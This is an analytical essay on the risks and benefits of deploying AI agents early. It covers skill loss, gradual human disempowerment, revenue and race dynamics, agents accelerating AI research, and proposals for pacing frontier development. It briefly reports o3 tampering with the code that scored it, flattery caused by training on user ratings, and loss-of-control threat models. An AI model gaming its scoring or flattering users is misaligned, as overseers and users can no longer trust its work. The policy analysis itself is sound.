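Firms could rely too much on agents overall even if each firm's decision is sensible. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models this using adaptive capacity (*z*), which runs from 0 to 1 and represents people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People build it by exploring, which includes diagnosing faults and trying alternatives, and it decays when they stop. AI that supplies finished answers reduces exploration.

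In Battu's main example, AI use (*a*) runs from 0 to 1, and the amount of exploring (*s*) is 0.85 − 0.6*a*. Capacity then changes at the rate

4*s* · *z*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*.

The first part is what people gain by exploring, and the second is what they lose through lack of practice. Because the gain depends on *z*², people who already have some capacity build more of it from the same effort. Battu argues that learning is easier where there are mentors and established routines. The *z*² assumption creates a threshold below which people lose capacity faster than they can rebuild it.

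| AI use, as a share of the maximum | Capacity that people can sustain | Level below which capacity collapses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 58% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 58% | None | Collapses from any level |

Raising AI use from zero to 50% reduces the capacity by about a quarter. Raising it slightly above 58% eventually eliminates the capacity, although performance on familiar tasks may show no sign of the loss while it happens.

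Private users tend to use AI too much because they get all of its immediate benefit but only part of the value of adaptive capacity. For example, a firm that trains a good problem-solver may lose her to a competitor, and other people learn from the work she documents. In Battu's illustration, the social weight on this capacity is about 17 times the private weight. The best level of AI use is then about 47% for society but 100% for private users, which is far beyond the threshold.

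If people withdraw the AI too late, capacity keeps falling even after AI use stops. With Battu's numbers, capacity recovers from any level above 0.05 once AI use returns to zero. Even at maximum AI use, falling to that level would take a little over seven times as long as unused capacity takes to halve. If unused capacity halved every five years, people would have about 37 years to withdraw the AI, though recovery from a very low level would be slow.

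These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If exploring built capacity only a quarter as fast, collapse would begin at about 8% AI use instead of 58%, and people would have to withdraw the AI before capacity fell below about 0.23. The threshold also disappears if people can rebuild a weak skill easily. The Norwegian doctors' results fit easy recovery better than collapse, but their exposure was too mild for a strong test.

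The effect can also reverse. AI that offers competing explanations, or asks for a person's own diagnosis before answering, may lead people to explore more and so raise their capacity. Battu therefore does not conclude that people should use less AI in general. In the experiments, participants who asked for hints or explanations did better than those who asked for answers, which is at least consistent with such a reversal.

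### Losing influence without a jump

Battu's model still contains a sudden collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any sudden change or any AI trying to seize power.

The argument starts with why large institutions serve people's interests. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army and the civil service. Companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People have influence partly because they are needed in these roles, and partly through voting and consumer choice. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, institutions can neglect people's interests with fewer consequences. A company or country that keeps people in their roles may lose out to one that replaces them with AI.

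Losses in one area can then make losses in others harder to resist. For instance, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to reverse the process, even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

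Suppose people hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year. After ten years they would make about 35% of the decisions they make now, and after 20 years about 12%. No single year would bring a shock, and society would have experience of every step, so the autonomy overhang could stay close to zero throughout. Early deployment could therefore prevent a jump in autonomy and still lead to a very bad outcome.

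Some critics reply that people with trustworthy agents could use them to notice what was happening and organise against it. Others point out that legal rights do not depend on work. Pensioners keep their votes and property, and they have a lot of political influence in many countries. Both replies are reasonable, but neither fully deals with competition. People may understand what is happening and still be unwilling to fall behind a rival. Pensioners also live in societies whose governments depend on other people's work, so their position may not show what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone's work.

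In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which would keep people necessary. But people would have to control it well enough to be worth employing, and the experiments on learning give some reason to doubt that they will.

Gradual disempowerment is also only a limited objection to deploying weak agents. Weak agents cannot replace people in most of the roles that give people influence, and keeping these agents off the market would not prevent disempowerment if strong agents arrived later. Early use could still make disempowerment harder to stop by creating habits and commercial interests before anyone has decided which decisions people should keep.

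### Keeping withdrawal possible

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. To correct an agent's mistakes, people first need to know when to stop it. Passi and Singh, who studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory, point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They want developers to build in points where users must inspect or redirect the work, and employers to give supervisors enough time and authority to act on what they find. These checks make agents less convenient, and too many interruptions would probably cause approval fatigue.

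When an agent is stopped, someone has to do its work. An organisation can test whether this is possible by switching its agents off on random days and measuring the results. The Polish clinics did almost exactly this when they turned their AI on and off by date, which let researchers notice the fall in detection. The switching did not prevent the fall, so a drill may reveal that people are losing a skill without giving them enough practice to keep it. Battu suggests apprenticeships, protected time for practice and having people diagnose difficult cases before they see the AI's answer. Records that people can read and a second supplier would also help, although the second supplier is of little use if its agents have the same fault as the first supplier's.

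Such reserves cost money. Suppose a person does a task for $10 and an agent does it for $1. A firm that gives all of its 100 daily tasks to agents pays $100. If it keeps ten of them for people, so that some staff stay in practice, it pays $190. That is much less than the $1,000 it paid before it had agents, but nearly twice what a competitor without a reserve pays. Few firms will keep a reserve if their competitors don't, even if all of them would be safer with one. Bank regulators deal with a similar problem by making every bank hold safe assets, even though it could earn more by lending the money out.

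## Does early deployment speed up AI development as a whole?

Early deployment may speed up AI development, which would leave less time to make sure people can still manage without agents. Selling agents brings in money for computing power and produces records that developers can train on. Agents also do AI research, and one company's launch can make its rivals hurry. But AI companies can use agents for research without releasing them to the public. If that use causes most of the acceleration, keeping agents off the market would save little time.

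### Revenue pays for computing power

Developers spend revenue from customers on chips and data centres, which they use to train stronger models that attract more customers. Anthropic's accounts show this well because the company filed in 2026 to go public. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports revenue of $16.95 billion in the three months to September, up from about $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most of it came from customers who pay by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model processes. Token revenue is only a rough guide to revenue from agents, because chatbots and document processing also use tokens, and some people use agents through subscriptions.

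*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The September version of the company's IPO filing put the figure at $518 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Commitments this large make sense only if Anthropic and its suppliers expect revenue to keep growing quickly. Agent sales therefore speed up development partly by persuading investors and suppliers that much larger sales will follow.

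Investors will also pay for AI development before it brings in much revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, and Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything. But $3 billion is less than a fifth of what Anthropic's customers paid in a single quarter. Without customers, a developer can get started but would struggle to reach today's scale.

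Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise train models. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that work on other models offset about 85% of the fall. A developer that stopped selling agents might likewise move chips from customers to research. Its research could speed up at first, and slow down only when the company could no longer afford new chips.

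Some of the money also reaches rivals. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion of its computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google develops competing models, so people who pay for Claude indirectly help pay for Google's data centres.

A developer can earn revenue without selling to the general public. If it sold agents only to screened businesses, it could probably keep much of its income, but society would learn less from the agents' failures.

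### Users' records become training data

When someone uses an agent, the developer can record the request, the agent's actions and whether the user accepted the result. The developer can then train the next model to do more of what users accepted. In 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor did this with a model that suggests the next edit to a program. The company reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

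Suggested edits give developers quick feedback, because users accept or ignore them within seconds. Users may not discover for weeks that an agent did a long task badly, and even quick approval can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

Contracts also limit which records AI developers can train on. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans for permission to train on their sessions, including Claude Code sessions. The change did not apply to business plans or to developers who pay by the token, so Anthropic may get few training records from the customers who bring in most of its revenue.

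No developer has published a measurement of how much such records speed up its progress. They are probably less important in programming and mathematics, where software can check an agent's answers and a company's own staff produce plenty of examples. They could matter more in fields such as law or hospital administration, where AI companies have little experience of the work. The public also has the least experience with agents in those fields, so deployment there would teach both society and developers the most.

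### Agents do AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research its agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the company's November report.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | Share that agents completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
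| Monitoring training runs | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not reliably measure how much the models improved. It could understate the improvement if researchers began delegating harder work, or overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

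Use of agents has grown even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Part of the increase came from a move to more expensive models. At the October rate, the median researcher would use about half a million dollars of AI a year, although running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. The company therefore needs a lot of money for this kind of research, and some of it comes from selling agents.

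OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, which doesn't show how much useful work they did. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this running time as more than three days of research output for every day that a human researcher worked. OpenAI also reported that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

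Speeding up some tasks also has a limited effect if others stay slow. Suppose agents do half of a research project ten times as fast as people and cannot help with the rest. The project then takes 55% as long, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did their half instantly, research would be only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck and also regards computing power as a limit.

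METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it.

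If the 1.9 figure is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure, the same calculation gives about 1.3 times. Both results depend on METR's guess, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

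This acceleration does not require public deployment. OpenAI's figures come entirely from its own staff, and a company that sold nothing could use its agents in the same way for as long as it could pay for them. Public release gives smaller developers and university researchers the same help, so it may spread the acceleration to them. But keeping agents for internal research would prevent little of the acceleration.

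Agents can speed up safety research too. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. The company attributes this growth to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, so agents account for only part of it.

### One company's launch makes rivals hurry

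A successful launch shows rivals what customers will pay for and threatens to take those customers away. Rivals usually respond by releasing something sooner, with less testing. The standard example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion. The next month Google announced its Bard chatbot, and a day later Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In April the New York Times described both companies as choosing speed over caution, in an article that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites. Nvidia's revenue from data centres rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the following year.

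Much of this would probably have happened soon anyway. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, and GPT-4 had finished training three months before ChatGPT came out. AI companies were arguably racing already. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

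The clearest evidence that the launch changed a rival's behaviour comes from Anthropic. The company had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it explained that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between the model and the best public ones was smaller. Holding Claude back had given the world some extra months at most, and other companies' releases removed the reason to keep doing so.

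ChatGPT sped up AI development only a little if it just started the investment surge a few months before GPT-4 would have, but the effect could be much larger if it permanently made companies more willing to release models early. The history doesn't show which happened, because Google and Microsoft would have been under growing pressure to release chatbots in either case.

ChatGPT is also an imperfect guide to the effect of another agent launch in 2026. Its launch surprised investors. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic already sell agents and watch one another closely, so one more product should change their plans less, unless it shows an ability they did not think possible.

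An experiment gives some support to the idea that companies respond this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They took account of their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants in a game have much less to lose than an AI company, and no regulators or employees to answer to. But the result suggests that a company may cut corners even when it understands the risk, because falling behind makes the risk seem more worth taking.

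Rivals can respond to a product before it goes on sale. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers go faster, so it evidently thinks information about internal work can speed up a competitor. But a public launch is harder to ignore than a rumour, and only a launch takes customers away from rivals.

In 2023 OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. It also pointed to its charter's promise to assist other organisations instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. If all the leading developers kept an agreement to limit computing power growth, one company's launch would be less likely to make another rush, and they could all keep selling existing agents.

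### When safer technology leads to more risk

Supporters of early deployment want developers to make agents safe enough for wide use. In a race, making a technology safer can increase the total danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), shows this with a model of two states that compete to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon.

Both states gradually learn more about the technology, at a rate that depends on luck. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but the greatest chance of a disaster that both sides would suffer. A state that masters the technology completely can use it without risk, so waiting has a benefit.

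If researchers make the most powerful version safer, each use becomes less dangerous, but both states have more reason to use it. In one of the paper's examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and a state that uses a version one step below its best has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the best version's chance of causing one is above about 20%, the states can settle on a cautious strategy in which they wait while one is ahead and use the weaker version if the other catches up. If that chance is below about 17%, they always use their best version.

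With the example's other numbers, when one state starts ahead, a 22% risk per use makes the total chance of disaster about 4%. If researchers cut that risk to 16%, the total rises to about 17%, because both states stop waiting.

This happens only under certain conditions. Stafford and colleagues prove it for states that are level with each other, when the weaker version is moderately effective and carries little risk, and their calculations suggest it also holds when one state is ahead. If the states are so hostile that they would use the most powerful version anyway, making it safer reduces the danger. The same is true once the technology is safe enough that both already use it at every stage. In the model, reducing hostility never increases the risk.

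In the model, a close race can also be safer than an unequal one. A state that is behind, fears losing and has a reasonable chance of winning will take risks that it would avoid if it caught up. This fits the behaviour of the players who fell behind in the experiment. But a state that is too far behind to have much chance will usually give up and wait.

Research in the model proceeds at the same rate whatever the states do, so this result is not evidence that safer agents speed up research. The states respond to safety by using riskier versions. They are also competing for a decisive military or political advantage, which is much more than a company gains by selling an office assistant. The result is most relevant to a developer that would have sold a weaker agent but whose safeguards make a stronger one just safe enough to release. If its rivals then do the same, the public may end up with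 larger steps in autonomy than it would have without the safeguards.

### Does more money still buy more speed?

In 2023, Christiano responded to worries about acceleration by arguing that extra excitement about AI has diminishing effects. Many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could, he said, and they were running short of chips, money and trained researchers, which attracting more enthusiasts would not quickly supply. He also observed that when people warn about acceleration from new products, ideas or recruits, the effects they attribute to each seem to add up to far more progress than has occurred.

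Over a year or so, early deployment may speed up one developer but hardly change the pace of AI development as a whole. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. When chips are scarce, much of such spending takes chips from other users or raises their price.

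Over several years the argument is weaker, because long-term orders pay for chip factories and data centres that nobody would otherwise build. Agents are also easing the shortage of researchers. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that these researchers would rather lose a given percentage of their staff than the same percentage of their computing power.

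METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If the pace of progress rises with the cube root of spending, doubling the spending would make progress only 26% faster. To shorten the doubling time to three months, a 20% increase in pace, developers would have to spend about 73% more. The cube root is an assumption, and a lower power would make acceleration more expensive. With a sixth root, developers would have to triple their spending to get the same 20% increase.

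### When does a smaller lag make up for faster progress?

Early deployment can shorten the lag between what agents can do and what people are used to, but it can also shorten the time agents' capabilities take to double. The capability gap depends on the lag divided by the doubling time, so it narrows only if the lag shrinks by a larger proportion than the doubling time.

The table uses a 12-month lag as a starting point and shows the case where early deployment cuts the doubling time from 3.6 months to 3.0. The 3.0 is hypothetical because nobody has measured this effect.

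| Doubling time | Lag in everyday use | Best public agents' time horizon, relative to what people are used to |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 10 times |
| 3.0 months | 12 months | 16 times |
| 3.0 months | 10 months | 10 times |
| 3.0 months | 8 months | 6 times |

The lag has to fall below ten months for early deployment to narrow the gap. That is a modest requirement, since a popular consumer agent could plausibly give many people this experience more than two months earlier. So early deployment could narrow the autonomy overhang even if it noticeably speeds up AI development.

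But strong agents would still arrive sooner. Going from today's best time horizon of 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes a little over six doublings, or about 22 months at the current rate and 19 months at the faster one if the trend continues. People can get used to an agent in weeks, but laws, factories and training programmes are much harder to speed up. In the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, time horizons would grow 64-fold at the faster rate instead of 32-fold, no matter how familiar legislators were with agents.

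The comparison changes if AI companies' internal use of agents would speed up progress anyway. Suppose internal use alone would shorten the doubling time to 3.2 months, and public deployment would shorten it further to 3.0. The gap would then narrow if the lag fell from 12 months to just over 11, and deployment would bring the 2,000-hour agent forward by only a little over one month instead of nearly four. Keeping agents off the market therefore gains society less time when more of the acceleration comes from internal use.

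## Can society get the same warning without wide deployment?

Wide deployment probably speeds up AI development, so another way of learning about agents would be better if people could learn as much from it. Evaluators could publish what agents can do. Developers could give agents to a small group first, or delay stronger models so that people have time to get used to existing ones.

| Approach | What people learn | Who learns it | Effect on the pace of AI development | Can people reverse it? |
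|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide early deployment | How agents fail in ordinary use, and how people and markets respond | Users, firms, officials and developers, but also criminals | Faster, through revenue and competition | Less easily as dependence grows |
| Publishing what agents can do | How agents perform in tests, sometimes before release | Mainly experts and officials | Slightly faster, if rivals learn from it | No, but publishers can hold back details |
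| Limited access | How agents fail with selected users | Participants and the developer | Small, unless the users are AI researchers | Usually |
| Slowing the strongest models | Nothing directly | Anyone who makes use of the extra time | Slower | Yes, but progress may then jump |

### Publishing what agents can do

In 2023, Christiano used his overhang argument to defend publishing test results and descriptions of what agents did well and badly. He accepted that this could speed up progress, because companies that had underestimated their models might invest more and researchers might fix the weaknesses evaluators described. But he expected developers to learn fairly little from the publications. They work with the models every day and already have a good sense of what the models can do, whereas officials and the public depend on what somebody publishes.

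He made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from the acceleration. He did not derive these numbers, and he had helped to set up the evaluation team whose publications he was defending. Both the benefits and the harm have probably changed since then. He expected information to be most valuable in the few years after 2023, while the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise. He also thought the acceleration did little harm, partly because slower progress later would make up some of the lost time, which is now doubtful. If, for illustration, the benefits have halved and the harm has tripled, a ratio of five becomes 0.8 and a ratio of ten becomes 1.7. The benefits may therefore no longer justify publishing everything.

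That team, ARC Evals, which later became METR, published a report in 2023 on whether agents could carry out tasks such as targeted phishing. By then it had evidence that its work could speed up development, because AutoGPT's creator had said he was inspired by a description of the team's evaluations in GPT-4's system card. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar agent anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had appeared earlier and independently.

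The team's best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk on balance. But some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns, so the team left out complete records of the agents' runs and its more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. It planned to show some of this material to AI companies and policymakers. By Christiano's reasoning, the companies would learn the least from it. Sharing the material privately but not publishing it makes more sense if the worry was that hobbyists and small developers would copy the designs. The team could also still publish the material later, whereas publishing it immediately would have been irreversible.

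When ARC Evals studied dangerous behaviour in AI agents, a person supervised every run and approved each action an agent took while browsing the web. In the phishing task, the experimenter played the victim. This test shows what an agent would write to a victim, but it is weaker evidence of how many real employees would be fooled.

Publication can also reveal what customers would never discover by using an agent. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *perplexity* of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting unseen text. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. The measurement comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

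METR's staff soon found that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Customers could see that models were improving, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

Pachocki wrote, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A rival who sees such a sudden improvement learns that it has a cause worth looking for, even if the chart does not show what that cause is. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, to publish his own company's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model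 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he said he was responding in kind.

Some of the most useful information is about the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers three things that selling agents to more people would not reveal: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power.

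However, reading about agents doesn't give people practice using them. A bank that reads about forged invoices learns that it needs a check on payments, but it has to use agents, or at least run a realistic trial, to find out how many genuine payments the check would delay. Legislators can act on written evidence, as several American states did in 2025 and 2026, but California's law did not cover the kind of test in which the Hugging Face attack began.

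### Trying agents on a small group

A developer can restrict an agent to screened customers, volunteers in a closed trial or its own staff. Such limited releases reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in new ways when staff began to use it, and the company could pause access because few people had it.

Screening makes a trial safer but less informative about misuse, because it keeps out the people most likely to misuse the agent. Criminals outside the trial also have little reason to develop a fraud that works on only a few hundred agents.

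Small trials are even less informative about how agents affect one another. If 1% of firms joined a trial and firms did business with one another at random, only one deal in 10,000 would have an agent on both sides. If half of all firms used agents, one deal in four would. A trial could partly solve this by recruiting firms that already trade with each other, such as a manufacturer and its suppliers. It would still miss problems that arise only when there are thousands of agents, such as many of them selling the same asset at once.

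Effects on the labour market are hard to detect for a similar reason. If 50 accountancy firms in a trial stop hiring trainees, most of the trainees will find jobs at other firms, and starting salaries will hardly move. The trial would measure the firms' savings but not the effect of every firm doing the same. Economists who study job programmes sometimes deal with this by offering the programme to a larger share of people in some towns than in others. A developer could likewise supply agents to most firms in one town and compare it with similar towns. That would no longer be a small trial, and the trainees could still look for work in the next town.

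Some problems also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more capable models to have more problems that short tests rarely reveal, including problems involving groups of agents, long tasks or memory. She therefore suggests that the required testing period might start at ten days and rise to as many as 90. Even 90 days would be too short to show whether staff lose skills over several years.

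Participants and the developer learn the most from a trial, and the developer may prefer to keep the results quiet. Outside evaluators working inside the company could help with this. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants a law requiring them across the industry, with roughly the access an employee has.

A trial that brings in little revenue may still speed up AI development if the participants are AI researchers. Annawang's proposal addresses this by having a developer register a fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. Staff could use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended, so the company would learn how the model fails before using it to help build its successor. The proposal would not stop the company from training the same model further during the wait.

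Limited access is easy to withdraw, and wide access may also be easy to withdraw for a short time. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, mentions that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Customers could presumably fall back on older models or other suppliers, so this is only weak evidence that society could do without agents altogether.

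### Slowing the strongest models

People could also keep using today's agents while developers take longer to build stronger ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He does not want development to stop, because he thinks that companies can build powerful AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

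Amodei's November essay announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. One was to delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

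A six-week delay may be a large sacrifice for one company but make little difference to everyone else. Lifland expects the delay to gain two to three days. If everyday use is a year behind the best models, that would shrink the tenfold gap by less than 2%. This estimate covers only the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may matter more.

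The other step was to try the 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to keep companies from reaching full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. They are fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126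 days is about a third of a year.

Critics thought this was far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström did a simpler calculation in which research stops completely during each wait. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow before Anthropic lost control, which gives 84 days in total. He objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait unless competitors did too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He thinks this probably requires an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He still welcomed the 14-day wait, partly because it gives a company practice at holding back.

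### Choosing what to limit

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on model capability depends less on fixed time periods, and the company suggests measuring capability by perplexity. According to Constantin, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but OpenAI has not said where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

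Kaplan supports shared measures and considers perplexity an excellent research tool. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would not have held back o3, the model that METR caught tampering with the code that scored it. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about a jump in autonomy, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train agents.

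Lorica adds that Anthropic thinks such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue despite a limit. Among models that anyone can download and run, scores on the capabilities index rose 52% as fast at the same perplexity as they did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Time horizons would then double about every seven months, and people a year behind the best agents would face a gap of about 3 times instead of 10. Across his confidence interval, the gap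 would range from about 2 to 6 times. The limit could well have a smaller effect, since companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes two further problems. First, a company could deliberately make its score worse. A model that never produced the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Second, companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. If someone stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, progress could quickly return to near its earlier trend.

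Almost every way of slowing AI, including waiting periods and limits on computing power, holds back some progress that could later arrive in a burst. Larsen and colleagues still think OpenAI's proposal would help. A delay is harmful overall only if the later burst does more harm than the extra time did good, and the burst may never come if developers raise the limits gradually.

### Which of these can go with early deployment?

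Publication can accompany any of the other approaches. It is particularly useful alongside wide deployment because it can cover models that customers cannot use yet. A limited trial usually just delays wide release. It is an alternative to wide release only if the developer never widens access, and then nobody learns about the effects that appear only at scale.

Rules can slow the strongest models and still allow early deployment if they restrict research but not sales. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish waiting periods that apply only to a developer's internal use from those that also cover public release. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is the first kind, stops the company from using a new model in capabilities research but does not by itself stop customers from using it. Customers could therefore get a new agent before it has helped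 build the next one. However, a rival developer could buy access and use the agent in its own research unless the rule applied to everyone.

The two approaches work well together in principle. If early deployment cut the lag in everyday use from 12 months to eight, the gap between the best public agents and the ones people are used to would fall from 10 times to about 4.7 times at the current pace of progress. Halving that pace instead would reduce the gap to about 3.2 times, and doing both would reduce it to about 2.2 times. A limit that held would also weaken the main objection to selling agents, because companies could no longer use the revenue to speed up progress straight away. They could still spend it on chips and research to use as soon as the limit rose.

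Rules that block the release of risky models are much harder to combine with early deployment. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises plans that require a company to persuade auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He objects, among other things, that this discourages companies from releasing models and from running tests in which the models might misbehave. People would then know less about what the best AI can do and might feel safer than they are. He would rather restrict research directly, for example by barring developers from using any model less than six months old to build new ones. The public could still use the newer models and find out how they fail.
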